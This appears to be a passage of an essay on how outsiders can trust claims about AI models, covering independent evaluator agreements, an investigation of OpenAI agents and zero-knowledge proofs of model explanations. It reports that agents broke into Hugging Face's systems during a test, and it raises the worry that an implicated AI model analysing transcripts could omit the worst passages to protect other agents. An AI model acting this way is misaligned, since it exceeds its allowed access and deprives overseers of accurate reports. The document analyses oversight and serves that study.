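Under the terms, Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they aren't allowed to publish any results about such models, even if they find a serious problem. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so this part of the assessment relies on influence, as a bank's assessment does.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an unusual rule that Apollo Research accepted. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a reasonable case for this, since an employee may be mistaken or speaking loosely. But an employee's remark may also be the only sign of a problem, and OpenAI can then keep the remark out of the report by declining to confirm it.

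If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and may disclose whether restrictions meaningfully affected its findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as an essential part of the agreement. Without them, when V says nothing, A can't tell whether V found no fault or wasn't allowed to mention one. If V can say "the company removed something important here", A at least knows not to count the silence as approval.

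### An assessment with most of the evidence removed

METR soon used this right. On 5 November, it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss.

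METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement between interpretations as well as its honesty in reporting the evidence. Cotra wanted to make trust in that judgement unnecessary. The redactions may have been justified, but they make the report weaker evidence for outsiders.

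On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which disagreed in part with its host, Anthropic. METR had read both the private and public versions of Anthropic's report. It agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A published disagreement is some evidence of independence, because a validator who only ever agreed would be hard to distinguish from one who couldn't object. The evidence would be stronger if METR had disagreed about the risk of catastrophe, which was the more serious conclusion.

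In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that METR can't be independent of Anthropic. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

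The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. A bank can't dismiss a regulator's examiners if it dislikes their findings, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement, though doing so publicly would be embarrassing. The social ties are also a weakness, but they partly result from the competence condition, because few people understand the newest models well enough to evaluate them and many of them know each other.

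Money raises a similar difficulty. Anthropic says in its announcement that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the equipment. Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. The public has less reason to rely on such an assessment, though it may still be a good way to find faults in a model.

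### Checking an account of why AI agents acted

An investigation in August 2026 was close to the task A would give V, because outsiders had to establish why an AI system had done something. OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

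The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied transcripts of what the agents did and wrote from 26 June to 13 July. The team noted in its second report that the records were incomplete, and OpenAI provided a fuller set of transcripts on 15 and 16 August. METR (2026) believes the fuller set greatly strengthened the report's scientific value. The episode also shows that a validator's competence can make up for some missing access, since the team had to notice the gaps before OpenAI could fill them. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note.

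The investigators were moderately confident. One of them wrote in a post, which The Code archived, that they got "some understanding of the events" and "a pretty good aggregate understanding" of the agents' written reasoning on some important topics. Limiting the second claim to "aggregate" understanding is sensible, because patterns across many transcripts can be fairly reliable even if the reasoning in any one of them is not.

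Still, much of the evidence for the agents' motives was their written reasoning, and models sometimes leave out or misdescribe what led to their answers. The investigators could be much surer of what the agents wrote than of why they acted. A test of a motive would change something and see whether the behaviour changed, as the researchers did when they replaced Claude's internal representation of Texas with that of California.

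The Decoder reports that METR later asked for investigators of such incidents to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also wants them to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and tools to search the training data for similar incidents. For more thorough work, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour goes away. That would test a claim about where the behaviour came from, which can't be settled from transcripts or weights alone.

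Critics of the August investigation complained that the team had no access to the model behind most of the activity. They also objected that the investigators had used AI models, including one responsible for some of the misconduct, to analyse the transcripts. That model could have left out the worst passages to protect the others.

Cotra's answer to such doubts is to publish the evidence. The report includes an appendix on its methods, but not the investigators' prompts to the AI or their code. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as Cotra can. This is probably true of the evidence it presents, but the AI helped select that evidence, and a reader without the transcripts can't tell what it left out.

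The investigator's archived post says the team had no strong reason to believe the AI would try to sabotage their work. The AI was in effect another validator, and the team trusted it because they had no evidence against it. In the same post, the investigator expects overseeing AI systems and understanding such incidents to get harder.

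## Proving that an explanation was computed correctly without revealing the model

The lender could send A a cryptographic proof with the notice instead of a validator's approval. A's computer could check the proof in under a second, without A seeing the lender's rule or trusting anyone who had seen it. If such a proof showed that the notice was sound, it would refute the argument's conclusion that A must either know the model from the inside or rely on somebody who does.

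### Commitments

The lender makes a commitment to its model by putting the model's weights and a secret random number through a public formula and publishing the result, a short string of characters. The string reveals nothing about the weights. The lender can still change its model later, but it can't find different weights that match the string.

The random number is essential for a small model. The lender's rule can be written as a table of 16 answers, and only 65,536 such tables are possible. If the lender committed to the table alone, A could put all 65,536 through the formula and see which one produced the published string. Including a long random number makes that search infeasible.

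### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) uses a citizen's income as an example of the hidden information. The citizen could prove, for instance, that their income was below some limit without disclosing the amount.

To see how this is possible, suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that a red ball and a green ball have different colours. Your friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to you again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and your chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the colours differ but hasn't learned which ball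 is red.

Proofs about models also rely on random checks. The lender's software turns the calculation into a long list of equations and encodes them as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the checker picks a random point from a set vastly larger than d, a wrong calculation will almost certainly fail. Random masking keeps the checked values from revealing the weights. In practice, a public formula determines the points, so the lender can send a single file instead of answering the checker's questions.

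Cryptographers call a proof system "complete" if true statements pass and "sound" if false ones almost never do. Both terms describe the proof system, so an explanation with a valid proof can still be unsound.

### How ExpProof produces an explanation

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) combines these tools to deal with two ways a secretive lender can cheat. The lender can use one model for decisions and another for explanations, and it can adjust the explanation method until the result looks harmless. Unlike *XAudit*, an earlier paper by Yadav and colleagues, *ExpProof* does not assume that the provider answers truthfully.

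It works as follows:

1. Before any applications arrive, the lender publishes commitments to its weights and to a secret random number. The model's architecture, meaning its layout without the weights, is public. So are the settings for LIME, the method that fits a simple formula to the model's answers near one input.
2. A sends an application and a random number of A's own.
3. The lender runs the committed model on the application to get the decision.
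4. It adds the two random numbers together and uses the sum to generate altered copies of the application.
5. It runs the model on every copy and fits LIME's formula to the answers.
6. It sends A the decision, the features with the largest weights in the formula, and a proof that it carried out these steps with the committed model.

The lender commits to its random number before it sees A's, so it can't keep generating copies until it gets an explanation it likes.

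Fitting the formula means searching for the weights with the lowest error, and repeating that search inside the proof would be slow. The lender instead proves that its result is close to the best possible. A second calculation, called the dual, gives a lower limit on the error of any formula. For example, if the lender's error is 0.503 and the dual gives 0.500, the lender's error is at most 0.003 higher than that of the best formula.

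### Speed and faithfulness

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three public datasets: Adult, which concerns income and has 14 features; German Credit, which has 20; and a set of credit card customers, which has 23. The models were small. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, with fewer than 1,000 weights, and the random forests had five or six decision trees each. The proof software required rounding the networks' weights to four decimal places, which reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

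The researchers also tried BorderLIME, a variant of LIME for applications far from the boundary between approval and denial. All the altered copies of such an application may get the same answer, which leaves LIME with no differences to explain. BorderLIME searches for a nearby application with the opposite answer and explains that one instead.

| | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
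|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.25 KB |

These times are for a server with 64 processors. They would be acceptable for a loan decision, and the customer's share of the work is tiny.

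To measure faithfulness, the researchers sampled 1,000 points near each applicant and counted how often LIME's formula agreed with the model. Four versions of ordinary LIME were about equally faithful, and BorderLIME was as faithful or more so. Fitting the formula to 5,000 altered copies instead of 300 made every version more faithful, but a proof would have to cover nearly 17 times as many runs of the model.

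The proof doesn't include the faithfulness score, so an explanation that agreed with the model at 60% of nearby points would have a proof just as valid as one that agreed at 99%.

### A valid proof of "high debt"

The proof shows that the lender knows weights that match its commitment, that a model with those weights gives this decision on this application, and that the stated version of LIME gives this explanation when applied to the same model. Whether the explanation is sound depends on the version of LIME.

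We can work this out for A. Suppose LIME makes each altered copy by flipping each of A's four facts with a fixed probability, and then fits a weighted sum to the answers. Leaving aside the randomness of the sample and LIME's penalty on large weights, the formula gives the facts these weights:

| Chance of flipping each fact | D | L | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
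| 25% | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

If each fact about A has a 10% chance of being changed in a copy, most copies closely resemble A, and the formula correctly picks out the postcode and the short time at the address. If the chance is 50%, the copies are a random sample of all 16 kinds of applicant, and the formula gives debt the same weight as each of the other facts. A has no late payment, so the postcode, the short time at the address and the high debt then tie as reasons for the denial. If the notice has room for one reason, random variation in the sample may make it "high debt".

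A would then receive a false notice with a valid proof, even though the lender had used the committed model and followed the published procedure correctly. Because the fitting step allows some tolerance, a dishonest lender could also submit a slightly worse formula that puts debt first when there is a near tie.

### Whether the committed model makes the decisions

The proof covers the decision as well as the explanation, so A can confirm that the committed model would refuse A. But the proof doesn't show that the lender refused A because of the model's output. A loan officer may have turned A down before the model ran, and the lender could generate the proof afterwards.

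The commitment doesn't show that the model is an approved one either. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes the guarantee in such systems as relative to the commitment. It ties an output to whatever weights the provider committed to, whether or not anyone else has examined them. If a regulator has approved the lender's model, someone has to confirm that the commitment is to that model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) mentions that an auditor could sign the commitment. Customers would also all need to see the same commitment, since otherwise the lender could use a different model for each of them.

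The proof also does not show that a reason is acceptable. It would be equally valid for a notice that gave the postcode as a reason, even if the law prohibited using it. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that a provider could train a model to make biased decisions while producing innocuous explanations, and ExpProof would certify those explanations too.

### Testing the committed model on new cases

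Luck and colleagues studied proofs that a secret model passes an audit, such as a test of whether an insurer's model decides claims accurately. A valid proof shows only that the model passed the stated check on the stated data. If a provider sees the test data before committing to a model, it can prepare one that does well on that data but badly on other data. Six of the nine published schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable to this attack.

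Their remedy is to have the provider commit to its model before the auditor draws new cases. The provider then proves that the committed model passes on them. Because the model is fixed before anyone draws the cases, good results on the sample are evidence about cases outside it.

Luck and colleagues designed this procedure for any property one can check on a sample, so an auditor could use it to check notices. Suppose each notice names a change that would have led to approval. After the lender commits to its model and its method of writing notices, the auditor samples 10,000 rejected applicants, and the lender proves that no more than 3% of the notices in the sample are false. By the bound in the paper, if more than 5% of all notices were false, the lender's chance of passing would be below one in a thousand. The auditor would learn this without seeing the model, though A's own notice could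 still be false.

### Proving the claim itself

A could get a much stronger guarantee if the lender proved the reason directly instead of proving that it had followed LIME. For the notice "you would have been approved at an unlisted postcode", the lender would prove that the committed model denies A and that it approves an otherwise identical applicant with an unlisted postcode. The notice means exactly these two things, so a valid proof of both shows that the notice is sound.

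The lender could not prove the statement "you would have been approved with less debt" if it were false, because the model would also deny the applicant with less debt and a false statement has no valid proof. Proving a true statement of this kind takes two runs of the model, compared with 301 for LIME with 300 altered copies, and nobody outside the lender needs query access.

Some claims about mechanism could be proved in the same way. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a language model's calculation layer by layer and commits to the intermediate values between layers. A lender using a similar method could prove that an intermediate value was "yes" for A, or that changing it would change the decision. But a proof can only be about numbers, so if the lender says that an internal value represents "risky neighbourhood", somebody still has to decide what would make that label correct.

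### Other explanations and larger models

Little research on such proofs concerns explanations. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts the work published between June 2017 and August 2025 into training, testing and inference (running a trained model), with no separate category for explanations.

In *Cognitive oracles*, Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto (2026) prove that software correctly computed class activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's answer. In their example, a small network checks satellite pictures to decide whether a forest's owner should receive carbon credits. An owner who disagrees can appeal to a human jury, which sees the map and settles the dispute. The proof protects the jury from a doctored map.

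Other work covers Shapley values, the averages behind SHAP. *ZK-Value* (2026) proves how much each piece of training data contributed to a model's performance. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Data Valuation* that this calculation traditionally requires a trusted third party with access to the raw data, which they also replace with a proof. *Verified SHAP* (2026) uses formal verification to compute a neural network's exact SHAP values or guaranteed limits on them. This addresses estimation error, which ExpProof doesn't do for LIME. But even with an exact SHAP value for debt, A wouldn't know whether less debt would have helped.

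Proofs that a model produced a given output now work for far larger models than ExpProof's. Gong and colleagues report that zkLLM proves a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof of about 200 KB. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a provable version of DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model. Its proofs stay the same size however big the model is. *FlashProve-Next* (November 2026) is aimed at commercial language model services.

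At zkLLM's speed, proving the 301 model runs behind a LIME explanation could take about three days, while proving a counterfactual would take at most half an hour.

If a language model writes its own explanation, one of these systems can prove that the committed model wrote it. The proof would show that a lender's employee hadn't edited the letter, but not that the letter was true. For example, a valid proof could have shown that Claude produced both its answer to 36 + 59 and its explanation that it carried the 1, even though that explanation was wrong.

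### What A still has to trust

A can't personally check the software that verifies the proof. ExpProof consists of about 3,700 lines of code built on two libraries, and an error in any of this code might cause a false proof to be accepted. Its type of commitment also depends on a secret number that someone generates during setup and must then destroy, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs. Many people can share the setup, which is then safe as long as at least one of them destroys their part.

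This is easier to trust than V's approval because any competent programmer can examine public software, whereas V needed access that only the lender could grant. One thorough examination also helps every customer. The choice of procedure is public too, so a consumer group that understood LIME could object to the 50% setting without knowing anything about the lender's weights.

It is harder to check from outside that the lender uses the committed model for its real decisions. To confirm this, A has to rely on an inspector who examines how the lender handles applications. The inspector needs access to the lender, though not necessarily to the weights.

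The argument's conclusion is therefore too strong. For a claim that someone can state as a calculation on a committed model, A needs neither inside knowledge of the model nor a trusted person who has it. A weaker conclusion still holds, which is that A depends on others to confirm that the proof is about the model in use and that the proved statement means what the notice leads A to believe. For claims that nobody can yet state so precisely, such as "the model has no hidden goal", A must still either have inside knowledge or trust someone who does.

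This approach also depends on the lender agreeing to supply a proof. A lender that wants to keep giving "high debt" as its explanation has no reason to supply one unless a regulator requires it.
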